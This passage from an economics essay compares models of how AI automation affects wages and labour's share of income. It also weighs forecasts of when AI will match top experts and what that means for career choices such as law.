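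Computers provide some support for a low value. Their share of US business income fell from 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously, because computing became so cheap that businesses spent a smaller part of their income on it. If everything AI produces did the same, most income would go to the people doing the work AI could not do.

Jones and Tonetti then look at the long run under three assumptions about the last tasks. The table sets their results beside those of the other models:

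| Model | Tasks left to people | Wages | Labour's share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korinek and Suh, unlimited complexity | Always some | May rise forever | – |
| Korinek and Suh, limited complexity | None that machines can't do | Collapse | – |
| Restrepo | Only supplementary work | Capped by the cost of computing | Falls to zero |
| Jones and Tonetti, some tasks never automated | A fixed set of essential tasks | Rise with output, slowly in the end | Rises to 100% |
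| Jones and Tonetti, automation never quite finishes | A share that shrinks towards zero | Rise with output | Stays near 63% |
| Jones and Tonetti, full automation | None | – | Falls to zero |

In all three models, a machine that can do a task is a perfect substitute for a person at that task. The models differ on whether people will always have an essential task that machines can't do, and that question can't be settled mathematically.

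We can't settle this from past growth either. When Jones and Tonetti assume that AI continues the historical pace of automation, their three futures look almost the same for 75 years, and labour's share of income looks normal until late in the process. If they instead assume that machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, full automation leads to explosive growth before 2060. These numbers are preliminary and depend on ChatGPT's estimates of which tasks industries had automated in each decade. They also leave out new tasks, which could become more weak links in this model.

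*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes much of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to weak links. Economists who expect these bottlenecks to persist forecast modest growth, while researchers who expect AI to remove them forecast much faster growth.

### Forecasts as inputs

Using these models requires assuming a date by which AI can do most expert work, and forecasts of that date differ greatly. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, has predicted that AI will fully automate most white-collar tasks within 12 to 18 months. Garicano, who quotes him in Silicon Continent, replies that such forecasters confuse automating tasks with eliminating jobs.

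Past AI predictions give some reason to take early dates seriously. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and found that most forecasters had expected too little progress, although company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. But many of those predictions concerned benchmarks and revenue, which are easier to measure than whether an AI can do a whole job. Suleyman and other company leaders also have a commercial incentive to predict early dates.

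Even if we knew exactly when AI could do a job, we wouldn't know when people would lose that job, because firms still have to adopt the AI, regulators have to allow it and customers have to accept it. But the differences between forecasts matter a lot to people choosing a career. A student who started a three-year American law degree in autumn 2026 will graduate in 2029. If the AI Futures Project's odds are right, AI may by then be better than the best lawyers at nearly everything they do. If people instead keep some essential legal tasks for several decades, as Jones and Tonetti expect for delicate negotiations, the same student could have a full, well-paid career.
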